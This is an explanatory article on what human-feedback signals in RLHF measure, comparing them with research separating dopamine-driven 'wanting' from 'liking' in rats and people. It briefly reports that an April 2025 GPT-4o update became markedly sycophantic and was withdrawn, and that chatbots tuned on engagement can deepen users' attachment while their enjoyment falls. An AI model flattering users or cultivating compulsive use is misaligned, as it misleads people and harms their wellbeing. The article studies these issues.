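# Wanting, liking and what human feedback to AI systems measures

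## Human feedback and what it is assumed to measure

Human feedback, in the training of AI systems, is any record of how people respond to what a system produces, such as choosing one answer over another, giving a thumbs-up, or coming back the next day. Chatbot developers turn these records into a numerical score and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Psychologists and neuroscientists have found that being drawn to something and enjoying it are separate processes that usually, but not always, occur together. This raises the question of which process the score tracks, if either.

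Suppose a user talks to a chatbot most evenings. In the first week she finds it funny and warm. By the fourth week she enjoys the conversations less, and would say so if asked during one, but she opens the app just as often and stays as long. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in four-week randomised trials, where the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots declined while users' attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. The developer has a record of this user's visits and a few thumbs-ups. It could also survey her at the end of the month, or ask whether she thinks the habit does her any good. These responses conflict, so the developer has to decide which to train on.

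### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. The first is to produce a model that can answer questions. A language model cannot do this reliably after its initial training on web text, because it only continues text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about federal funds and plant breeders' rights. Further training on examples of questions with good answers produces a model that gives the name and stops.

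Next the developer collects comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, people ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developer then trains a reward model on these pairs. This is usually another language model, with its last layer changed to output a single number for any prompt and answer. Training raises the number for answers people chose and lowers it for answers they rejected.

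In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to read the answers, so the chatbot is trained towards high scores whether or not a person would agree with them. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective for this reason. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because optimising too hard against a proxy makes the answers worse.

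The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. During training, the reward model receives a penalty for each comparison, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make the average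 penalty over the whole dataset as small as possible.

This process discards a lot of information. A figure of 73% could come from one person who wavers between A and B, or from a hundred people of whom 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. If the dataset pools everyone's choices, both cases lead to the same scores. The process also discards how strong each preference is. Some early projects asked annotators to rate each pair on an eight-step scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, then reduced the answer to A or B before training.

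The formula also makes a more basic assumption, that each answer has a hidden score which people's choices reflect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that standard practice takes this for granted and that real data may violate it. They prove that when no set of scores can reproduce the observed choices, fitting the model returns the closest match the formula allows. For example, if people pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, no three scores can reproduce those choices. If every pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50/50 split for every pair, instead of the 70/30 split in the data.

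Even when the fit is perfect, the data contain only the probabilities that people choose one answer over another in a given context. They don't show why people chose as they did. People could be picking the answer they enjoyed, the one they thought correct, or the one shown on the left, and the same procedure would turn any of these choices into a score.

### Where the feedback comes from

Paid annotators, usually hired through specialist vendors, supply most of the comparisons in the classic recipe. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, as delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, with long written instructions on priorities and corner cases. Annotators may have no use for the answers they compare. They read someone else's question, or hold a conversation just to produce a comparison, and choose the better response. Other language models now also produce much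 of the preference data. The mix of human and model data behind the latest commercial models is not public, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Ordinary users give ratings inside the product, mostly with a thumb up or down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such ratings can enter training. OpenAI scores answers during reinforcement learning on several weighted signals, and for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, it added one based on users' thumbs. Before a release it also tries the new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs, their side-by-side preferences and their patterns of use. (OpenAI withdrew that particular update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, that is, too eager to please.)

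The third source is user behavior, which the product logs without anyone having to give feedback deliberately. It includes how long users stay on a page, whether they close the tab, and whether they ask the same question again. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that uses all three sources to train AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those rankings supplies the main reward. Separate models predict what users will do next, such as whether they will give a "love" reaction or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team found the user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It ended up using only the predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples.

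The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured from aggregate user behaviour. So the annotators' comparisons were a way to estimate something about behaviour. Ratings can be used in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports how researchers chose a training signal for the Meta AI assistant by checking which reactions correlated with users still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-ups on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. "Love" reactions had the strongest correlation, and the researchers chose them partly for that reason and partly because they tended to go to encouraging, positive replies. These correlations don't show that a better-liked answer makes anyone stay. But a developer who picks a rating because it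 predicts return visits is using it at least partly as a measure of retention.

### Constructs, indicators and validity

Psychologists who build tests call the quantity they mean to measure the construct, and the observable response they use to measure it the indicator. Validity is the degree to which the indicator reflects the construct. Nie and colleagues give a rationale for each signal they tried, and each rationale is in effect a claim of validity. They take continuing the conversation within ten minutes to indicate engaging and satisfactory content, and a thumbs-up to indicate a helpful or accurate response. Both claims are plausible, but either could be wrong. For example, a user who got a useless answer may also write again within ten minutes to repeat the question.

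Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this vocabulary to RLHF and identify three unstated assumptions in the standard procedure: that people hold a preference about the answers in front of them, that the annotation task captures that preference, and that combining annotators' responses recovers the true signal when they disagree.

Other researchers had already challenged the last of these, arguing that disagreement can come from real differences in values, which averaging hides. Ghafouri and colleagues question the other two. Sixty years of survey and decision research has found that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion (non-attitudes) and will form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (constructed preferences). Annotators can also interpret the same wording differently. Asked which answer is more helpful, one may look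 for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Even if each annotator is consistent, the developer still averages three different measurements under a single label.

They accept that the assumptions hold reasonably well when annotators understand the criterion the same way, already have stable views, and work with an interface that doesn't distort their answers. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet those conditions. Questions about whether a reply is harmful, politically neutral or appropriate to someone in distress meet them less often.

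Even if all three assumptions hold for the user who returns every evening, so that her preferences are stable and the developer measures them without error, it is still unclear what those preferences are about. "Prefer" can mean several things that economists and psychologists distinguish.

### Four kinds of utility

The distinctions come from Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it for the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which they infer from people's choices. Kahneman and colleagues call the modern notion decision utility and Bentham's notion experienced utility, meaning how good or bad something feels while it is happening. They add predicted utility, a belief about how an outcome will feel, and remembered utility, a person's later evaluation of how it felt. They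 class remembered utility as a retrospective measure of experience, but it differs from the moment-by-moment record often enough to need separate treatment.

Economists dropped Bentham's notion because they held that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure, and that nobody needs to. They reasoned that a rational person who cares about pleasure will choose whatever brings the most of it, so economists can learn everything they need from the choice. Inferring what people value from what they choose is known as revealed preference. The idea appeals to anyone with a log of user behaviour, because such data is plentiful and doesn't depend on what people say about themselves.

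Kahneman and colleagues reject both arguments. They reply to the first that pleasure is no more private than loudness or felt warmth, which psychologists routinely measure with orderly results that are similar from one person to the next. They answer the second with the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His decision utilities for the two toasters are equal although his experienced utilities differ greatly, and nobody could infer that difference from a record of which toaster he used.

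People with normal memories can go wrong in a similar way. In one experiment, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its end, with almost no weight on how long it lasted. The volunteers chose by remembered utility, and the milder ending had improved the memory. People can also fail to predict their future tastes. In two other experiments, participants had the same food or music repeatedly for a week and did not foresee how their taste for it would change.

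Choice is still useful as evidence. Kahneman and colleagues expect the assumption of utility maximisation to be a good approximation in many situations and a bad one in others. They don't think its failures justify overruling people's choices, because there are other reasons to leave people alone, such as the value of freedom and the risk that those with the power to interfere will abuse it.

Some invented numbers show how the four utilities can easily differ for the chatbot user. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, her evenings with the chatbot felt like an 80 in the first week and feel like a 50 in the fourth, and that the novel beside her bed would give her a 60. Her experienced utility is now higher for the novel, but she opens the app anyway, so her decision utility is higher for the chatbot. Perhaps she still has the first week in mind and expects a 75, in which case her predicted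 utility is too high and her choice is sensible given the forecast. Or she may expect nothing in particular and respond to the notification on her phone, which would leave the same log. Neuroscientists call this kind of cue-triggered pull incentive salience, and it can occur without any expectation of pleasure.

Her remembered utility is harder to guess. If she judged the month the way the volunteers judged the cold water, she would average her best evening (95) and her last (45) and rate the month 70, which is higher than anything she has felt lately. But the experiments behind that rule used short episodes that people underwent passively, so it may not apply to a month of conversations.

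She could also report what she thinks of the habit, which none of the four numbers measures. She might think the evenings would be better spent with friends, however pleasant the chats. Or she might believe the chats have made her less shy, and approve of them even though they now bore her. This is a considered judgement of how good something is by some standard, and it needn't match what she wants or enjoys. Annotators make such judgements all the time, as when they mark a dull answer about tax as the better one because it is correct. Lambert cites work in development economics that draws a related distinction between asking what one wants and asking whether one thing is better than another. OpenAI's list of what it weighs in choosing reward signals includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like them. Kahneman and colleagues also leave room for such standards.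 They restrict their analysis to situations in which a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion, and they add that this does not cover all human outcomes.

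## How experiments separated wanting from liking

Most of the evidence that being drawn to something and enjoying it are separate processes comes from experiments on rats, many of them by the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues believed that wanting and liking necessarily went together, and that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure.

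### The theory that dopamine produces pleasure

Dopamine neurons start in the midbrain and release dopamine mainly in the striatum, which includes the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens. They respond to food, sex and addictive drugs. When researchers give a rat a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, the rat gradually stops working for food, much as it would if the food stopped coming. The neuroscientist Roy Wise inferred that the food had lost its pleasure. He described dopamine signals as "translated into the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". Wise later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, but many people still think of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical.

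Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, trace the problem to how researchers measured reward. Researchers recorded what animals chose, how much they ate and how hard they worked, and inferred from this how much the animals enjoyed the reward. But these behaviors show how strongly an animal pursues something, so the inference works only if animals pursue things exactly as much as they enjoy them. Otherwise, a rat that no longer presses a lever for sugar might still enjoy sugar that arrives without effort.

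### Measuring pleasure in a rat

To test Wise's theory, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on pursuit, and they found one in studies of babies. Even on the day they are born, babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Rats react similarly. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws for sugar, and they gape, shake their heads and rub their chins for bitter quinine. In a taste reactivity test, the researcher runs a solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat doesn't have to look for the food or choose it. The researcher films the rat's face from below and counts the positive and negative reactions in slow motion.

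Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, argue that these reactions track pleasure and are not mere reflexes to sweetness and bitterness. Sugar and weak salt water taste different, but both produce the positive reactions, and rats prefer both to plain water. The same taste can also produce different reactions at different times. Hungry rats react more positively to sugar than full ones do, and rats that became ill after a sweet drink gape when they taste it again. These adjustments depend on the forebrain. If researchers disconnect a rat's forebrain from its brainstem, it still makes the movements, but it no longer adjusts them to its hunger or learns new aversions.

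Berridge and his colleagues use "liking", in quotation marks, for what these reactions measure, a basic process that normally produces conscious pleasure but can also occur without it. A rat's tongue movements therefore show that it "likes" sugar, but they do not show what, if anything, it feels. This makes "liking" different from experienced utility, which is a feeling by definition.

### Rats without dopamine

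In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues reported that rats still showed normal taste reactions after losing about 85% of the dopamine in the neostriatum. But the remaining 15% might have been enough for normal reactions, or the pleasure might have come from dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which nobody had measured.

Berridge and Robinson designed the 1998 study to answer both. They injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons and ten control rats with a harmless solution. Most of the rats given the toxin then ignored food, even when it was in front of them, and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by tube. The analysis covered only the 12 rats that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the taste tests. Eight of these had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, and three of those eight had lost more than 99% in both the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens.

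The rats still "liked" sugar. They made as many positive reactions to it as the controls did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. They also reacted to quinine with the usual disgust.

The researchers also tested whether the toxin had cut off the forebrain and left only reflexes. They gave the rats a new sweet drink and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. After three rounds, the rats with hardly any dopamine reacted to the drink with disgust, as the controls did, so they could still learn to dislike a taste, which requires the forebrain. The sedative diazepam, which increases normal rats' positive reactions to sugar, also increased them in the depleted rats. In the three most depleted, the average number of positive reactions rose from about 5 to 14, although three animals were too few for the change to reach statistical significance.

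An inability to move doesn't explain the results either, since rats with this kind of damage can still lick, chew and groom themselves. And the test can detect a loss of pleasure. Rats with damage to the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, also stop eating, but they react to sugar with disgust.

The main weakness is that only three rats had lost nearly all the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In the group of eight, the average loss there was 85%. The results also differ when pleasure is measured another way. Rats lick sweet liquids in bursts, which are shorter when the liquid contains less sugar. As *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out, drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as if the drink had become less pleasant. Castro and colleagues argue that such measures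 mix pleasure with motivation, because a rat has to approach the drink and keep drinking. This is plausible, but it means the case for intact pleasure depends heavily on facial reactions.

Dopamine activity also changes with how pleasant a taste is. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) reports that dopamine release in part of the rat accumbens was higher in response to sugar than to quinine, and that the response to a taste changed as the rats learned to dislike it. This is compatible with Berridge's view, because a pleasant taste could cause dopamine release without the dopamine causing the pleasure.

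### Rats with extra dopamine

If dopamine produced pleasure, more of it should make sugar more enjoyable. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this in rats by stimulating the lateral hypothalamus with electrodes. This stimulation makes rats eat, partly by activating dopamine neurons, and some researchers had suggested that it did so by making food taste better. The rats ate over four times as much with the current on. But Castro and colleagues report that the stimulation did not increase the rats' positive reactions to sugar and, if anything, increased their disgust reactions.

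The current affects many brain systems besides dopamine, so a second experiment used a more selective method. Researchers injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens of rats that had learned to associate a sound with a reward. During the test no reward came, but the rats briefly worked harder for it whenever the sound played. As Berridge describes it, amphetamine made these bursts of effort much larger. It did not change how hard the rats worked between sounds, or their response to a sound that had never gone with a reward. Dopamine stayed high for about an hour, yet each burst faded within a minute or so of the sound ending. The extra dopamine had strengthened the rats' response to the cue without making them work harder in general. Berridge calls this cue-triggered pull incentive salience, or "wanting".

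### Where "liking" comes from

If dopamine doesn't produce "liking", something else must. Pecina and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic hot spot in nucleus accumbens shell*, injected tiny amounts of an opioid drug at different points in the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. The drug made rats eat more wherever it was injected, but it increased their positive reactions to sugar only in one spot of about a cubic millimetre. *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports two to four times as many positive reactions there as in other parts of the region. Negative reactions to a bitter taste fell by 25%.

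Berridge calls such places hedonic hotspots. His group has found others in the ventral pallidum, the cortex and the brainstem. Opioids and several other brain chemicals can double or triple "liking" when researchers inject them there, but dopamine cannot. The hotspots seem to work only as a network. If researchers stimulate one and suppress another, "liking" does not increase, although "wanting" still may. Berridge concludes that "liking" depends on a small and fragile circuit and "wanting" on a large and robust one. He suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

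*Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) reports another hotspot, in a part of the striatum that receives signals about smell. Much of this work comes from a single laboratory, so results from other groups are especially valuable. *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot* (Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues, 2026), from a group in Zurich, links feeding for pleasure in mice to a hotspot towards the front of the shell. All of these studies concern food.

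### The salt experiment

Learning could also explain the "wanting" seen in the experiments so far. A cue may attract an animal simply because the animal has learned that something good follows it. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested this explanation by teaching rats to expect something bad after a cue.

A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater ran into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. They soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever, on the other side, was followed by sugar, and the rats approached and nibbled it. They ignored a third lever, which was followed by nothing.

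After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies lose sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so these rats had never been short of it. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They still nibbled the sugar lever as much as before and ignored the third one.

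This result is hard to explain if the animal stores a value for each cue and updates it from experience. In a simple version of such learning, each experience moves the stored value V part of the way towards the reward r that followed:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old)).

Suppose the salt is worth −10 to a normal rat and +10 to a rat short of sodium, and that the learning rate α is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's stored value is very close to −10. Becoming short of sodium doesn't change that value, because the rat has had no new experience. When the rat tastes the salt in its new state, the value rises to −8, then to −6.2 after a second taste, and it only becomes positive after the seventh. The model therefore predicts that the rat will avoid the lever at first and gradually stop avoiding it, but the real rats changed their behavior before they had tasted the salt in the new state.

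Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is at each encounter, by combining what the animal has learned with its current state. After several days with normal sodium levels, the salt lever partly regained its power to repel, again before the rats had retasted the solution. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier experiments that support this conclusion, in which rats had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they became short of sodium, they drank the sour or bitter liquid even though it contained no salt and they had not yet tasted salt in that state.

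Learning still mattered in this experiment, because the rats would have had no reason to prefer this lever to the third lever without knowing that it meant salt. Learning models can also account for the result if they include the animal's bodily state, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) does. But the experiment rules out the idea that "wanting" depends only on a value stored from past rewards.

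Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) describes it as the only known food that can either punish or reward depending on bodily state. The study found that dopamine neurons in rats normally respond to salt with reduced activity, but respond with strong peaks after sodium loss. The salt lever experiment also doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking". Over 80% of the sodium-deprived rats made positive facial reactions to the lever itself towards the end of its appearances, and they also "liked" the salt when they received it.

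### What incentive salience is

Incentive salience is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, gains when dopamine-related systems in the brain respond to it. This pull draws the animal's attention to the reward or cue and makes the animal approach it and work for it. Its strength depends on what the animal has learned about the cue and on the current state of those brain systems, which hunger, stress and drugs can change. It usually comes in short peaks. In humans, vividly imagining a reward may be enough to trigger it.

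Conscious desire, or wanting without quotation marks, depends on what a person remembers and expects. Someone may want to see a dentist because she believes the visit will prevent pain later, without feeling any urge to go. Berridge thinks that incentive salience, or "wanting", usually adds urgency to conscious desires, so people rarely notice the difference. But the two can conflict, and some experiments on drug users suggest that "wanting" can guide people's actions without their awareness.

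Habits, in the classic sense of automatic responses to a stimulus, can also make people act without a conscious desire. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had done it without noticing. Incentive salience attaches to a thing rather than to a fixed movement, so it can produce new behaviour. The rats had no habit of approaching the salt lever, because they had always avoided it. They had practised with the sugar lever, and Robinson and Berridge accept that this may have made it easier for another lever to become attractive. But practice alone would also have drawn them to the third lever.

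Incentive salience also differs from predicted utility. Based on their experience, the rats should have expected the salt to taste bad. Berridge argues that an animal relying on such expectations would have to taste the salt again before seeking it out. He notes that people short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving it. Incentive salience can therefore respond to a new need faster than deliberate planning. It can also lead people to pursue things they correctly expect not to enjoy much.

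In 2008, Berridge and Aldridge classed incentive salience as a form of decision utility. Incentive salience can make a person more likely to choose an option without changing how much pleasure they expect from it. If a notification affects the chatbot user as the reward sound affected the rats, she may open the app even though she correctly predicts that she would enjoy her novel more.

### Addiction as excessive "wanting"

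Terry Robinson and Berridge first applied the distinction to drug addiction in 1993. They wanted to explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and why some people crave drugs more and more without enjoying them more. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, present the theory as a short argument:

1. In vulnerable people, repeated and intermittent use of addictive drugs makes the brain's dopamine systems more reactive to the drugs. This is sensitisation.
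2. Sensitisation lasts long after drug use stops.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting", especially in response to cues, and does not produce "liking".

Cues for the drug will therefore trigger more and more "wanting" in these people, even after they quit, whether or not they still enjoy the drug. The first premise also explains why many users never become addicted, since not everyone is vulnerable. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

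According to an older theory, people become addicted because they take drugs to escape withdrawal. In this account, repeated use weakens the pleasure and strengthens the unpleasant after-effects, until relief becomes the main motive. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, and that withdrawal may increase "wanting". But they argue that if relief were the main cause, people would stop being addicted once they felt better. Many relapse months after completing detoxification, and people can become addicted to cocaine even though its withdrawal symptoms are often mild and short.

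Other researchers explain addiction as a habit that has become too strong. Robinson and Berridge object that many modern studies call any behaviour a habit if it persists after the reward has lost its value, which would include behaviour driven by "wanting". Habit also doesn't easily explain how resourceful addicted people can be, since finding money, locating a dealer and negotiating a purchase require new plans every day. Some habit theorists reply that addictive habits carry a special feeling of having to act. Robinson and Berridge answer that this feeling sounds like a motivation, so the explanation no longer rests on habit alone. They accept that people may "want" the act of taking a drug as well as the drug itself. They also agree with researchers who emphasise weakened self-control, but regard it as a failure to restrain urges that "wanting" creates.

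The most serious dispute is about opioids such as heroin and morphine. Much of the original evidence came from stimulants, which act strongly on dopamine. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) responds to critics who doubt that the theory applies to opioids. Aldo Badiani and colleagues argue that dopamine seems crucial when animals give themselves stimulants but not when they give themselves opiates. David Nutt and colleagues point to brain scans of people with heroin addiction, in which injected heroin produced a high but no detectable dopamine release.

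Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans are insensitive. In one of the two studies that did find dopamine release after an opioid, the signal changed by only 8–9%, but calibration work suggests this may correspond to a roughly fivefold increase in dopamine. They add that the studies with negative results tested people on methadone, a replacement opioid, 24 hours after their last dose, when tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitisation. They also cite many imaging studies in which pictures or other cues for opioids activated reward regions in users' brains.

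These replies leave open whether the theory holds for opioids. Robinson and Berridge themselves describe the evidence on opioids and human dopamine release as scant and somewhat contradictory, and neither of the positive studies used heroin. They also limit the theory to people who develop compulsive use and remain prone to relapse, so finding many opioid users without sensitisation would not count against it. That makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can identify sensitised people independently of their drug use. The experiments on sugar and salt would still be valid even if the theory fails for opioids.

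### When "wanting" and "liking" come apart

In ordinary life, "wanting" and "liking" mostly rise and fall together. Hunger makes food both more attractive and more pleasant, and people usually seek out what they have enjoyed before. This is why researchers could treat the two as one process for so long. The experiments separated them by intervening in the brain:

| Condition | Pursuit or eating | "Liking" |
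|---|---|---|
| Hunger, for food | Increases | Increases |
| Sodium loss, for salt | Increases | Increases |
| Opioid drug inside the accumbens hotspot | Increases | Increases |
| Opioid drug elsewhere in the accumbens shell | Increases | Does not increase |
| Near-total loss of dopamine | Stops | Stays normal |
| Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus | Increases | Stays the same or falls |
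| Sodium loss after damage to the central amygdala | Does not increase | Increases |
| Drug sensitisation, according to the theory | Increases | May stay the same or fall |

Amygdala damage can produce the reverse of addiction, liking without wanting. Castro and colleagues describe rats with this damage that still reacted to salt with pleasure when they were short of sodium, but no longer looked for it.

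Most of these conditions are extreme. Berridge expects everyday changes in "wanting" to be matters of degree, with stress, excitement or a tempting cue making an existing desire stronger. He also thinks that some especially vulnerable people may become sensitised without drugs, and that this could explain compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. A person who keeps returning to something she enjoys less than before might be sensitised in this way, or she might be acting out of habit.

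## Whether the distinction holds in people and can be measured

Unlike rats, people can say how much they want something and how much they enjoy it, so researchers can compare these reports with behavior and sometimes with facial expressions. But researchers cannot ethically destroy a volunteer's dopamine neurons, so the human evidence is less direct. Most of it comes from people with an illness, people who use drugs, and healthy volunteers who have taken a pill.

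### Patients, drug users and volunteers

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, so its patients are the closest human equivalent to Berridge's depleted rats. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients who were apathetic about food and other rewards still gave normal liking ratings for sugar and for chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, a review, also describes patients' pleasantness ratings for sugar solutions as intact and says their craving for sweets may increase. However, *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review of human taste studies, cites one study that found no difference between patients and healthy people and another that found a difference at high sugar concentrations.

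A minority of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues note in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (2020) that this often happens without a matching change in how much the patients say they like these activities.

Researchers can also lower dopamine in healthy people for a few hours, for example by depriving the body of the amino acids it needs to make dopamine. Robinson and Berridge cite several experiments in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted drugs and other rewards, but not how much they said they liked them. The effect on motivation does not appear in everyone. In *The Effects of Acute Dopamine Precursor Depletion on the Reinforcing Value*, O'Hara, Keyes and colleagues (2016) had women work for the chance to exercise,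 and increased the work required until they gave up. Lowering dopamine made 15 healthy women give up sooner, but made no difference to 17 women who had recovered from anorexia and who worked harder for exercise to begin with.

The psychologist Marian Fischman let cocaine users press one of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On one day, they could choose between salt water and a very low dose of cocaine. The users noticed no pleasure or arousal from this dose, and it had no measurable effect on the heart or circulation. They said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, and that they were not choosing cocaine over placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. In a similar experiment, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they described as a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo.

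Robinson and Berridge regard these choices as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. The researchers who ran the morphine experiment drew a narrower conclusion, that a drug can reinforce behaviour without any effect that people report. If each infusion made people more likely to repeat whatever they had just done, they would press the cocaine button more often even if it never became attractive to them. So the experiments show that choices and reports can diverge, but they don't show that incentive salience is the reason. Someone who saw only the log of button presses could correctly infer that the users preferred cocaine. If they also inferred that the users enjoyed it, they would be wrong by the users' own account.

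Unnoticed influences also affect desire in people who don't use drugs. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which happy or angry faces, flashed too briefly to see, changed how much ordinary adults wanted a drink afterwards. The participants noticed no change in how they felt.

### Measuring effort, faces and ratings together

Korb and colleagues designed an experiment on people that closely resembles the work on rats. They gave 131 healthy volunteers one of three pills. Forty-two took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, 44 took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which pill.

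The main task began three hours later. The rewards were sips of milk with different amounts of chocolate flavour, and gentle strokes on the forearm, given at different speeds by an experimenter behind a curtain. All the milks contained the same amount of fat and sugar. Each volunteer first tried the rewards and ranked them.

In a typical trial, a picture showed which of their two favourite milks or strokes the volunteer could win. The volunteer rated how much they wanted it, then squeezed a handgrip for four seconds. Squeezing harder raised the chance of getting that reward, and anyone who missed out received their least favourite instead. Afterwards they rated how much they had liked what they got. Throughout, electrodes recorded activity in one muscle used to frown and another used to smile, in effect a substitute for the taste reactions measured in rats.

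Amisulpride and naltrexone both reduced effort for food. Volunteers squeezed with 80% of their maximum force on average on the placebo, compared with 75% on amisulpride and 74% on naltrexone. Neither drug clearly reduced effort for touch. Both drugs also increased frowning when volunteers saw a picture indicating that food was coming, which Korb and colleagues interpret as a sign of less pleasure in anticipation.

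The drugs seemed to have different effects once the reward arrived. On the placebo, volunteers smiled more at rewards they rated higher. This pattern was weaker on amisulpride and reversed on naltrexone, so that people smiled less at rewards they rated higher. The result fits the rat experiments, in which opioids affected "liking" and dopamine did not, but the statistical evidence is weak. Korb and colleagues ran many tests on the muscle data, and after correcting for this, the p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A separate Bayesian analysis did support a difference between naltrexone and the placebo. But the difference between naltrexone and amisulpride was not significant even before the correction, so the experiment doesn't establish that only the opioid blocker affected smiling.

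Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking. The volunteers rated carefully enough to distinguish between rewards, giving their favourites an average of 5.0 for liking on a scale from −10 to +10, their second favourites 1.8 and their least favourites −1.2. Their ratings also fell during the session as they tired of the rewards. Korb and colleagues' statistical models predicted the ratings better when they left out which drug each person had taken.

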